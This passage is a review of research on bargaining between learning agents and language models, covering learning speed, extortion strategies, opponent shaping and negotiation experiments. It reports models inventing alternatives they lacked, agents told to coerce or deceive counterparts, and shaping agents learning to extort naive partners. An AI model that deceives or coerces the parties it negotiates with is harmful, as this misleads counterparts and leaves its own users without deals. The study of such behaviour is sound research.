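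These experiments date from 2020 and used small networks trained from scratch. Chen and colleagues' 2026 work on coalition threats adds a way to calculate how an agent's power changes from state to state, which a single Shapley value for the whole game doesn't show. It doesn't show whether agents that learn by trial and error would close the gap that Bachrach and colleagues found.

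## Learning speed and foresight about the other learner

Most of the learners discussed so far adapted at the same pace as their partners. If one learner settles on its behaviour earlier, the other can keep adjusting to it, and that alone can make their shares unequal.

Suppose two agents divide ten units by demanding 4, 5 or 6, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than ten. At first, each picks its demands at random. Against a random partner, demanding 4 always earns 4, demanding 5 earns 3.33 on average and demanding 6 earns 2 on average. If agent 1 learns much faster than agent 2, it settles on 4 while agent 2 is still choosing at random. Agent 2 then learns to demand 6, because agent 1 always demands 4.

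Agent 1's only disadvantage was that it learned from a partner that had not yet learned anything. A better fallback could have protected it. If agent 1 got D whenever the demands clashed, demanding 5 against the random partner would earn it 3.33 + D/3, which is more than 4 if D is above 2. With a fallback of 3, for example, agent 1 would settle on 5, and agent 2's best reply would also be 5.

### When the slower side gets more

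Biologists have described a similar effect in mutualisms, relationships that benefit both species. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King effect*, found that the slower-evolving species is likely to get the larger share of the benefits. The Red Queen theory, by contrast, holds that species evolving alongside each other do better by changing quickly.

The same can happen between social groups. Members of a small group meet members of a large group more often than the reverse, so they learn how to deal with them sooner. Rubin and O'Connor (2017), in *Discrimination and Collaboration in Science*, summarise earlier models in which two such groups divide ten units. The small group's faster learning puts it at a disadvantage if the high demand is below 7, but gives it a weak advantage if the high demand is 7 or more.

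The size of the low demand explains the difference. When the three demands are 1, 5 and 9, demanding 1 earns the least against a random partner, while 5 earns 3.33 and 9 earns 3. The faster group therefore gives up low demands first. The slower group soon meets too few low demands to gain from demanding 9, while the faster group still meets enough. For agents that always choose the best reply, as in the ten-unit example, the calculated boundary is a high demand of 6.67, close to the 7 in the models.

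In Rubin and O'Connor's simulations, agents are on a network and bargain only with those they are linked to. If ten links connect a majority of ten to a minority of five, each majority member has on average one partner in the other group, and each minority member has two. If all partners start with random demands of 4, 5 or 6, the chances that each demand is an agent's best reply are as follows.

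| Partners in the other group | Best reply is 6 | Best reply is 5 | Best reply is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two | 1/9 | 1/3 | 5/9 |

An agent with two partners should demand 6 only if both demand 4, and it should demand 4 if either demands 6. Minority members therefore start with lower demands, and the majority learns to expect them. Most simulated populations still reached an equal division, but the majority was more likely to get the larger share when the minority was small. In Young's model, by contrast, a group gains from seeing more of the other side's past demands.

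### Traders that offer and traders that accept

*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) found that slower learners had an advantage among neural networks that trade fruit. The agents move around a grid with apple and banana trees. Apple farmers harvest apples reliably but succeed in only 5 percent of their attempts to harvest bananas, which they get more reward from eating. Banana farmers have the opposite skills and tastes, so both can gain from trade.

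To trade, an agent chooses one of 18 offers, such as one apple for two bananas. If a nearby agent is making a compatible offer, the environment swaps the fruit. Johanson and colleagues penalised the agents for going hungry, which taught them to carry spare fruit. Without the penalty, there was almost no trade.

When both kinds of tree were equally common, both roles earned about 1,000 units of reward per episode and an apple cost one banana. Johanson and colleagues then added two actions that accept the best nearby offer, one for buying apples and one for buying bananas. Every agent could still make offers, but after some training only the banana farmers did so, and the apple farmers accepted. The price of an apple fell to 0.83 bananas, and the agents traded more often. Banana farmers now earned almost 1,500 and apple farmers just over 1,000, so nearly all of the extra reward went to the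 side that made the offers.

Johanson and colleagues repeated the experiment 14 times with different numbers of apple or banana trees. In every run, one role made all the offers. This was usually the role with the rarer fruit, which should get a good price anyway, so the price needs to be compared with the one at the same tree settings without the accept actions. Relative to that baseline, the price moved in favour of the offer-makers in all 14 runs. Each setting had only one run, but if the direction were random, all 14 would favour the offer-makers only about once in 16,000 attempts.

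The offer-makers also had to compete with one another. In 10 of the 14 runs, they used two or three different offers. With equal numbers of trees, for example, each banana farmer sometimes offered one banana for two apples and sometimes two bananas for two apples. Johanson and colleagues suspect that the farmers used the first offer to get a better price and the second to win more trades.

They attribute the shift in prices to the speed of learning. An agent that accepts has two actions instead of 18, so it settles sooner, and the offer-makers then adjust their prices to it. But the accepting side is also in a weaker position, like the responder in the ultimatum game, and would be even if both sides learned at the same speed. The advantage disappeared when both sides had to make offers, but that change removed the difference in position as well as the difference in speed. An experimenter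 could separate the two explanations by keeping the accept actions and slowing the learning of the agents that use them.

### How an extorter ties the other side's gain to its own

Settling early hurt the apple farmers because they settled on accepting. An agent that settles early on a tougher policy can make its partner adjust instead. The best-known case comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

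In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a family of fixed policies for this game, called zero-determinant extortion. Let X be the extorter and Y the other player, with average payoffs of sX and sY in a long game. X can enforce the relation

sX − P = χ(sY − P),

whatever Y does. P is the payoff from mutual defection, here 1, and χ is a number above 1 that X chooses. P plays the part of the fallback, since either player can make sure of at least that much by always defecting. With χ = 3, X's gain over the fallback is three times Y's.

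X's policy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Write p_CD for the probability after X cooperated and Y defected, v_CD for the fraction of rounds with that outcome, and so on. In a long game, X's rate of cooperation is the same whether one starts counting at the first round or the second, so

v_CC(p_CC − 1) + v_CD(p_CD − 1) + v_DC p_DC + v_DD p_DD = 0.

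X then chooses its probabilities so that the number multiplying each v is proportional to (x − P) − χ(y − P), where x and y are the two players' payoffs in that outcome. This makes the whole sum proportional to (sX − P) − χ(sY − P). Since the sum is zero, sX − P = χ(sY − P). The table gives one such policy for χ = 3.

| Last round (X, Y) | Payoffs (x, y) | (x − 1) − 3(y − 1) | Chance that X cooperates next |
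|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | −4 | 0.85 |
| X cooperates, Y defects | 0, 5 | −13 | 0.50 |
| X defects, Y cooperates | 5, 0 | 7 | 0.27 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the third divided by 26, plus 1 if X cooperated in the last round.

If Y always cooperates, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation (CC) and X defecting while Y cooperates (DC). Then −4v_CC + 7v_DC = 0, so both players cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11 and X defects in the other 4. Y gets 3 × 7/11 = 1.91 per round on average, and X gets (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11 = 3.73. Each would get 3 under mutual cooperation, which is also the Nash bargaining solution for these fallbacks.

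Y would get only 1 by always defecting, so a learner that follows its own rewards moves towards cooperation, even though X gains three times as much as Y does. X punishes defection through its ordinary moves, so it doesn't need the binding declarations that Nash's threats require. But the policy works only if Y adapts and X does not. If Y keeps defecting, X also gets 1 and has a reason to change. A good outside option for Y would also limit X. If Y could leave for 2 per round, X could not use a χ above 2.67, because Y would then get less than 2 even by always cooperating.

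### Agents that plan around a naive learner

Press and Dyson derived their policies mathematically. Learning agents can find similar ones through opponent shaping, which means choosing actions for their effect on what the other agent will learn. An early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), predicts the other agent's next update and accounts for it when computing its own. This requires knowing the other agent's learning rule and reward, and LOLA usually predicts only a few updates ahead.

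*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, an agent that looks much further ahead. M-FOS treats a whole episode of the repeated game as one step of a larger game. It observes the policies that both agents used in the last episode and outputs its own policy for the next one. The other agent then updates in its usual way. M-FOS learns to maximise its total payoff over 100 such updates, so it can accept a low payoff in one episode if the other agent will cooperate more afterwards. It does not need a model of the other agent's learning rule, but in this version it does see the other agent's exact policy.

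Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) dropped that requirement in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. Their agent, Shaper, is a single network that observes only the play. It keeps its memory from one episode to the next, so it can detect how its partner is changing, and it learns to maximise its total reward over all the episodes with that partner.

The table gives the payoffs when each method played against naive learners. In both groups' versions of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2. A lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3.

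| Game and method | Shaping agent | Naive learner | Each of two naive learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 | −1.98 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.98 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.0 |
| Grid-world version, Shaper | 22.4 | 21.5 | 5.6 |

Against M-FOS, the naive learner did worse than if it had always defected, which would have guaranteed it −2. Extortion alone can't push the naive learner below that level. M-FOS begins with tit-for-tat, copying the other agent's last move, until the naive learner mostly cooperates. It then alternates between an extortion-like policy and defection. The naive learner changes its policy only gradually, so it keeps cooperating for a while after cooperation no longer benefits it.

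Lu and colleagues tested this explanation with an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy and immediately plays a near-best reply. M-FOS could no longer profit from an opponent's slow adjustment, but it still scored −0.71. The two agents' payoffs lay almost on a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as the extortion relation predicts.

In the grid world, shaping helped both agents. Agents collect tokens for cooperation and defection, and the mix they carry sets their chance of cooperating when they interact. In the first 20 episodes, Shaper picked up almost all the tokens, especially those for defection. This left the naive learner with cooperation tokens, and it learned that cooperating brought higher rewards. Both agents earned about four times as much as two naive learners did together in the same game. M-FOS even earned less than its naive partner, 15.5 against 23.9.

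Many learners update from a batch of games played in parallel, so a single action by a shaping agent has little effect on what they learn. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) derives a training rule that adds up these small effects over the whole batch. A network trained with this rule, which saw only the history of play, learned to extort naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma. When trained with the M-FOS rule instead, the same network defected from the start and earned less.

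Meulemans and colleagues also tested a game in which two agents pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and each can temporarily freeze the other. Their agent led its naive partner to do more of the cleaning and to freeze it less often. The partner still earned more on average than it did with agents trained by the other methods. An unequal division of the work can therefore be better for the exploited agent than the arrangements it would otherwise have learned.

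### Foresight for the responder

An agent in a weak position can also use foresight. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) studies an ultimatum game in which the proposer can split $10 evenly or keep $8 and offer $2. The responder always accepts the even split and learns how often to accept the $2. The proposer earns more from the even split if the responder accepts the $2 less than 62.5 percent of the time.

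Suppose the proposer currently offers the even split with probability one half. After each round, it changes this probability by a tenth of the difference between its payoffs from the two offers.

| Responder accepts $2 | Responder's payoff now | Proposer's next chance of an even split | Responder's payoff after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 3.10 | 52% | 3.18 |
| 70% of the time | 3.20 | 44% | 2.98 |

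A naive responder compares the current payoffs. A responder that predicts the proposer's next update accepts less often than a naive one, because rejecting offers makes even splits more attractive to the proposer.

Hutter found that a LOLA responder lowers its acceptance rate for some combinations of the two agents' policies. A responder using a related method, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), never does so in this game. Hutter plotted only the direction in which the agents would learn from each starting point, so the result does not show what split they would finally reach. It does give a reason for refusing low offers, which the responders in *Decoding fairness* had to discover through occasional experiments.

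### More foresight than the other side

In Hutter's other experiments, each agent can predict how its opponent would act against it. Both agents also use LOLA or SOS, with a setting for how large a learning step each expects the other to take. The true step size is 1, and a higher setting is roughly like looking several updates ahead.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with a setting of 3 did no better than an opponent with a setting of 1, and both earned close to the payoff for mutual cooperation. The result was different in Chicken, where two drivers approach each other and each can swerve or go straight. Each driver gets 30 if both swerve and −30 if both go straight. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 40 and the other gets 0. The table shows the LOLA agent's average final payoff in each row.

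| Agent's setting | Against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 |

An agent with a setting of 3 does well against all three opponents, but an agent with a setting of 10 gets almost nothing against the less foresighted ones. It predicts that the other agent will move ten times as far as it really does, so it may be conceding in response to changes that haven't happened.

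Dividing a fixed amount is more like Chicken than the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides can do well through mutual cooperation. In Chicken and the demand game, each side prefers a different stable outcome, so an agent can use foresight to steer the other towards its own preferred outcome. In one of Hutter's examples, the more foresighted SOS agent learned to go straight whatever its opponent did, and its opponent learned to swerve.

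### When both sides try to shape each other

If two players both use fixed extortion policies, neither gains anything. If both use the same χ, then sX − P = χ(sY − P) and sY − P = χ(sX − P). Substituting one into the other gives sX − P = χ²(sX − P), which holds only if both players get P. Agents that keep learning can leave these policies, but the policies they learn next aren't always better.

In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, a crash gives each player −100 and no other outcome is worse than −1. Two LOLA agents averaged −86 each. LOLA goes straight early on because it treats the other agent as a naive learner that will respond by swerving, so when two LOLA agents play each other, neither gives way.

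The first few updates can also determine which side wins. M-FOS normally starts from a random policy, and by the time it could influence LOLA, LOLA was already going straight, so M-FOS got −0.94 and LOLA got 0.87. When M-FOS could also learn its starting policy, it got 0.5 and LOLA got −1.5.

Two M-FOS agents did much better together, with average payoffs of −1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma and −0.01 in Chicken, both close to mutual cooperation. Lu and colleagues trained them mainly against naive learners at first and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. Meulemans and colleagues explain why this order helps. An agent first learns from naive partners that it can influence others, and it develops an extortion policy. When it then meets another extorter, which rewards cooperation and won't quickly give in, it can best raise its own payoff by cooperating more. Because both agents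 do this, they move from extortion to cooperation.

In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, groups made up only of shaping agents stayed in mutual defection, while groups that also included naive learners learned to cooperate. Looking too far ahead could also prevent cooperation. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they predicted a few of each other's updates, but when they predicted many, each tried to extort the other and both earned little. A naive learner trained against one of these agents gave in to it, which confirms that the agent was extorting rather than just defecting.

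Khan and colleagues paired agents that had trained only against naive learners, with no further training. In the grid world, two Shaper agents earned about 16.5 each, less than with a naive partner but three times what two naive learners earned. Two Good Shepherd agents, an older type without memory, earned nothing. When Shaper met M-FOS, it did slightly better, with 7.3 against 5.1, but both earned far less than with partners of their own type, so an agent can get the larger share of a much smaller gain.

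Results for agents of unequal ability also depend on how the stronger one trained. Lu and colleagues report that M-FOS exploits LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, getting −0.73 while LOLA gets −2.09. They trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better result for each opponent. This result came from a genetic algorithm, which keeps random changes that raise the agent's payoff. When they used reinforcement learning instead, M-FOS got −1.03 and LOLA got −1.02, so the two cooperated almost equally. M-FOS could look just as far ahead in both cases, but it exploited LOLA only when trained with the genetic algorithm.

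## Bargaining between language models

The agents described so far learn a division by playing the same game many times. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually starts a negotiation with its tendencies already set by training. Its developer trained it to predict text and then rewarded it for answers that people or automatic checks rated highly. When two of these models negotiate, each reads its instructions and the messages so far and writes a reply. Its parameters normally stay the same, so a failed negotiation doesn't change how it will behave in the next one.

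Unlike a Q-learner, which receives its fallback whenever a demand fails, a language model only reads in its instructions that it has another offer. Whether it then demands more depends on what it learned in earlier training.

If one model gets a larger share than another, it may have had more leverage, such as a better fallback or less to lose by waiting. It may also be the better negotiator, or its owner may have given it better instructions. Most experiments vary only one or two of these factors.

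### Stronger and weaker models in the same market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining skill in a market for real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees of the company, which develops Claude, told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees.

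Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every employee's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets was real. It was all-Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The same person, with the same goods and instructions, could have Opus bargaining for them in one market and Haiku in another. People with Opus completed 2.07 more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. If the two effects are additive, an Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer gets about $5 more than a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold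 it and $38 when Haiku did.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that skill matters. The price effect may not come entirely from haggling, because prices exist only for completed deals and Opus agents may have found better trading partners.

The employees noticed little difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a difference that chance could explain. But none of the Haiku deals were carried out, so the employees judged them without experiencing the results.

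A company ran this pilot study on its own models, with volunteers from its staff trading with colleagues. One volunteer asked for an agent that would seem "nice and not a haggler". Strangers or competing firms might bargain harder, which could widen or narrow the gap between the models.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Items from sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found a difference of about $1, which was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. The employees chose their own instructions, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between models, but it suggests that setting a higher asking price helped sellers more than asking for a tougher style.

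### Measuring skill apart from the fallback

When two sides have different fallbacks, their payoffs alone don't show which negotiated better. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) therefore score each model by its gain over its fallback, divided by the two sides' total gain. They had 13 models negotiate cases adapted from business school courses, such as a job offer, with each side knowing only its own fallback.

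The ranking gives each model a skill number. If two models' numbers differ by θ, the stronger one's expected share of the gain is 1/(1 + e^−θ), before adjustments for its role and for who speaks first. For example, a difference of 0.4 gives it about 60 percent. GPT-5 was clearly the best in a scenario where price was the only issue, but the leading models were too close to separate in scenarios with several issues. GPT-5 did at least as well as trained business students when it negotiated with them.

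These scores remove the advantage of a better fallback, so a high rank doesn't show that a model knows how to use one.

Opening high is part of how skilled models bargain. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful model opened far above its cost when selling, then conceded enough to reach a deal. It got the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of agreement. As a buyer, the most accommodating model got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

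In the Nash demand game, a greedy demand risks ending the negotiation. In these talks, an opening offer could be refused and replaced, so it was a much less risky way to test how much the other side would concede.

### Alternatives that the models ignored

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) changed leverage directly. Two copies of the same model negotiated the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, so a price of $230,000 would split the gain equally. In the basic version, the median price was $230,000 when people negotiated with each other. For the four models, all small ones from OpenAI, the medians were between $225,000 and $228,500.

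The researchers then wrote six scenarios that gave one or both sides a strong alternative and little time pressure, or a weak alternative and a lot of time pressure. The table gives the median price in thousands of dollars when the models also had background information about the house and the neighbourhood.

| Scenario | Price should be | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
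| Strong seller | Higher | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak buyer | Higher | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Strong buyer | Lower | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak seller | Lower | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Both strong | In between | 230.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| Both weak | In between | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

Only GPT-4.1-mini's prices differ in the right direction, averaging about $1,900 more in the two scenarios that favour the seller than in the two that favour the buyer. Prices for o4-mini average about $5,000 less in the scenarios that favour the seller. Without the background information, both of these models settled at $225,000 in every scenario.

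Some of these prices could not have moved as predicted. GPT-4o-mini's price was already at the seller's minimum, so a stronger buyer couldn't push it lower. But the price also didn't rise when the seller was stronger, although it could have. Likewise, GPT-4.1-nano's price stayed at the buyer's maximum even when the buyer had the advantage.

In alternating-offers bargaining, an outside option matters only if it beats the deal its holder would otherwise get, but time pressure should matter either way. The scenarios changed both in favour of the same side, so the lack of a change in price counts against these models. If the price had moved, however, the design could not have shown which change was responsible.

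Shah and colleagues say that people, unlike the models, adapt to the situation. Their human data come from an earlier experiment with the basic version, so the data don't show how people would have handled the six scenarios. The researchers also conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but four small models from one company are weak evidence for this, and the results of Project Deal and *PieArena* contradict it.

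Language also lets an agent claim a fallback that it doesn't have. In the basic negotiations, o4-mini invented an alternative 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for people. The Q-learners in the earlier experiments could not do this, because they could only name demands.

### Patience as a number in the prompt

Language models respond more clearly to stated patience. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply contract negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low. If they don't agree within ten rounds, both get nothing. The instructions give both agents the payoff formulas and both discount factors.

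The table compares the buyer's average share, when each model negotiates with itself, with the share in the game's equilibrium.

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

The equilibrium accounts for the buyer's private information but is close to Rubinstein's formula, which gives averages of 11 and 89 percent if each side goes first half the time. The models gave the more patient side a larger share, but the two rows differ by 31 percentage points, while theory predicts 78. All nine models were closer to an even split than the equilibrium. People in the laboratory experiments with unequal fallbacks also responded less than theory predicts.

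Liang and Xu call patience the strongest driver of the division because it accounts for 90 percent of the variation in the buyer's share that their design explains. But the design explains only about 15 percent of the total variation, so patience accounts for about 14 percent of the total. The calculation covers patience, the type of buyer, who goes first, and whether the model is a company's strongest, middle or weakest, but not which company made the model.

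In Rubinstein's model, a discount factor measures a party's patience, or how little it loses by waiting. A language model loses nothing by waiting, and a round of messages takes seconds, so its discount factor is an instruction that its owner can choose. In these experiments, the other agent also read this number, so the results don't show how much of the effect comes from the patient agent holding out and how much from the other agent giving way.

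An owner may gain by giving its model a false discount factor. Liang and Xu calculated what each side would earn at its owner's true discount factor after negotiating with a different one. When a seller's true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average if they negotiated with 0.9. This fits Rubinstein's theory, in which a party gains if the other side overestimates its patience. But when a buyer's true factor was 0.9, five of the nine models did better with a lower one, which the theory doesn't explain. Each setting had only 15 negotiations per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

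A program that follows Rubinstein's formula exactly can do badly against real opponents. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent that competes against people and other AI agents. It calculates its offers and uses a language model only to write the messages. With a discount factor of 0.999 against an opponent's 0.9, the agent would demand 99 percent under the formula, or only 1 percent if the two factors were swapped. Arnold limited the shares to between 30 and 70 percent to avoid such offers.

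The agent also had to estimate its opponent's patience from the opponent's demands. One unusually high demand raised its estimate of the opponent's discount factor from 0.82 to 0.92, and the agent responded with a large concession. Arnold later limited how far any single offer could move the estimate. With these and other corrections, the agent's best rating in bargaining was close to the median of the field.

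### Models that favour one side of the deal

In Liang and Xu's experiments, the company that made a model predicted the division of gains better than the model's rank among that company's models. When the same model played both buyer and seller, buyers averaged 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. The 30-point gap between OpenAI's and Alibaba's models is about as large as the effect of patience in the table above.

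The researchers also paired the strongest models from different companies. The table gives the buyer's share in percent, including each model's results against itself.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38 | 43 | 66 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54 | 54 | 79 |
| Qwen3-Max | 59 | 61 | 91 |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gets the most as a buyer and GPT-5.2 gets the least, whichever model is selling. Qwen3-Max is also by far the weakest seller. The simplest description is that its bargaining favours the buyer whichever side it represents. This explains how a buyer can get 91 percent when the two sides are equally capable.

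Liang and Xu describe Google's Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest in these mixed pairings, partly because it averaged 67 percent as a buyer. That average overstates its strength, because one of its two opponents was Qwen3-Max, which concedes the most as a seller. Gemini-3-Pro still comes out ahead in a fairer comparison that averages both roles against the same opponent, with 56 percent against GPT-5.2 and 59 percent against Qwen3-Max.

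When both models came from one company, the stronger model did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 left the smaller GPT-5-mini 35 percent when selling and got 52 percent when buying. Project Deal also compared two models from one company, so its results don't imply that a more capable model would win against another company's model.

Liang and Xu don't identify the cause of these differences. Alibaba's models still favored the buyer when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language can't be the whole explanation. Companies train their models on different text and with different rewards, and either difference could produce this pattern. As with the identical agents in Kamp and Fish's hiring market, one side can get much more for reasons other than its bargaining position.

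In the mixed pairings, patience had a larger effect than the choice of model. The buyer's share averaged 46 percent when the seller was much more patient and 81 percent when the buyer was much more patient. Swapping the two models' roles as buyer and seller changed the buyer's share by only 7 to 18 percentage points.

### Pressure that ends in no deal

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) distinguishes threats from warnings in messages about what happens if talks fail. A message is a threat if the sender signals that it will worsen the other side's bargaining position unless that side changes. Saying that the talks may fail, or that the sender is prepared for its fallback, is not a threat unless the sender uses it as pressure.

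The rule's idea of a threat is broader than Nash's. Its example, "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further", makes agreement harder but leaves the other side's fallback unchanged.

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether pressure between language models works. In one experiment, two agents scheduled a meeting for their users. An agent scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an undesirable slot or no meeting. When the researchers told the first agent to negotiate fairly, it got its preferred slot in 2.7 percent of runs. They then told it to use persuasion, coercion or deception. For coercion, they also gave it tools to penalize the other agent.

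| Instruction | First agent's preferred slot | No deal |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |

The coercing agent won its preferred slot about 20 times as often as the fair negotiator, but coercion hardly raised the average score. If all its remaining runs ended in an acceptable slot, the coercing agent would average 0.54, while the fair negotiator could average at most 0.51.

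An agent that turns down an acceptable slot gives up a payoff of 0.5 for a chance at 1, so it gains only if the other side gives way more than half the time. The agents told to coerce got their preferred slot just over half the time. In Nash's theory, both sides foresee the consequences of a threat and reach an agreement, so nobody has to carry it out. Here, nearly half of the negotiations failed, leaving both users without a meeting.

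The effect of coercion varied with the partner. It raised the first agent's score in 9 of the 18 pairings of models and lowered it in 7. Most of the failures occurred when the partner was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Smith and colleagues explain that such partners tended to offer a compromise and the first agent held out for more. It would have done better to accept the compromise from these partners and pressure only those that gave way.

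The failure rate for coercion may be somewhat too high, because these runs ended after 8 turns instead of the usual 12. The results also measure the effect of telling a model to coerce rather than the effect of a threat. Two Claude models expressed a threat in only 21 of 4,461 coercion runs across the experiments, all in the scheduling task.

### Training on negotiations

Reinforcement learning can change these habits. A model trained this way learns from reward, as the earlier agents did, but it usually stops learning before anyone uses it.

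An untrained model may give in too easily. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a model buying an item listed at $275 with a target price of $209. It opened at $209, so any higher offer would exceed its target, and it eventually paid $275. After two stages of training, the second using reinforcement learning, phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" appeared in 13.3 percent of its messages. These phrases resemble a commitment, but the model can still make another offer after using them.

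Training can also make up for a model's smaller size. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer with 30 billion parameters outscored an untrained model with a trillion.

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained language models of four sizes to act as sellers negotiating contracts with several terms. They tested each seller in the same 1,152 negotiations against two leading models it hadn't met in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. Deals scored from 0 for the seller's worst possible contract to 1 for its best. At the same learning rate, training raised the average score by 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.078 for the largest. With a higher learning rate, a model with 12 billion parameters improved from 0.525 to 0.601. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.515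 and 0.504 as sellers. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

The two larger trained sellers usually stated terms in their first message, which untrained models seldom did. Those terms would have given the sellers an average score of about 0.75 if the buyers had accepted at once, and the final deals were worth about 0.13 less. The best models in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament also opened high and then conceded. Tabacof and Joglekar can't tell whether the new openings caused the higher scores.

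Some of what a model learns may apply only to certain partners. When trained at a much higher learning rate, the smallest seller made most of its gain against GPT-5.6-Terra, whose relatives had played the buyers in training. It gained much less against Claude Sonnet 5.

These results don't show whether training makes a model use leverage, because none of them tests the same trained model with both a good fallback and a poor one. A penalty for failed negotiations can also teach a model to avoid walking away. In Tabacof and Joglekar's experiment, a failed negotiation scored −0.3, so any deal was better than none.

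The training method runs several negotiations from the same starting point and compares each score with the average of the others. Suppose three runs end in deals worth 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 to the seller, and the fourth fails and scores −0.3. The 0.4 deal beats the average of the other three runs, 0.33, so training makes it more likely. If the seller had a fallback worth 0.6, the failed run would score 0.6 and that average would rise to 0.63. Training would then make the 0.4 deal less likely and slightly favour walking away.

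Bergemann and colleagues first trained models to imitate successful negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the deals back but reduced the models' share. The researchers attribute this to a reward that didn't distinguish sensibly refusing a deal from accepting a loss.

Some models accept deals worse than their fallback. Liang and Xu told their agents to reject any contract that would lose money, since failing to agree would leave them with zero. In 19.2 percent of negotiations between the weakest models, one side still accepted such a contract. The figure was 0.6 percent for the middle models and zero for the strongest.

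A model would need to train on negotiations in which its fallback varies and is stated in its instructions to learn to demand more when that fallback is better. It would also need partners that respond to its fallback. If buyers ignore a seller's alternatives, as the models in the house negotiations mostly did, a seller with a good offer from someone else gains nothing by mentioning it. The seller can still gain by holding out longer, because it loses less if the talks fail.

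## Which fallbacks a fair agreement may count

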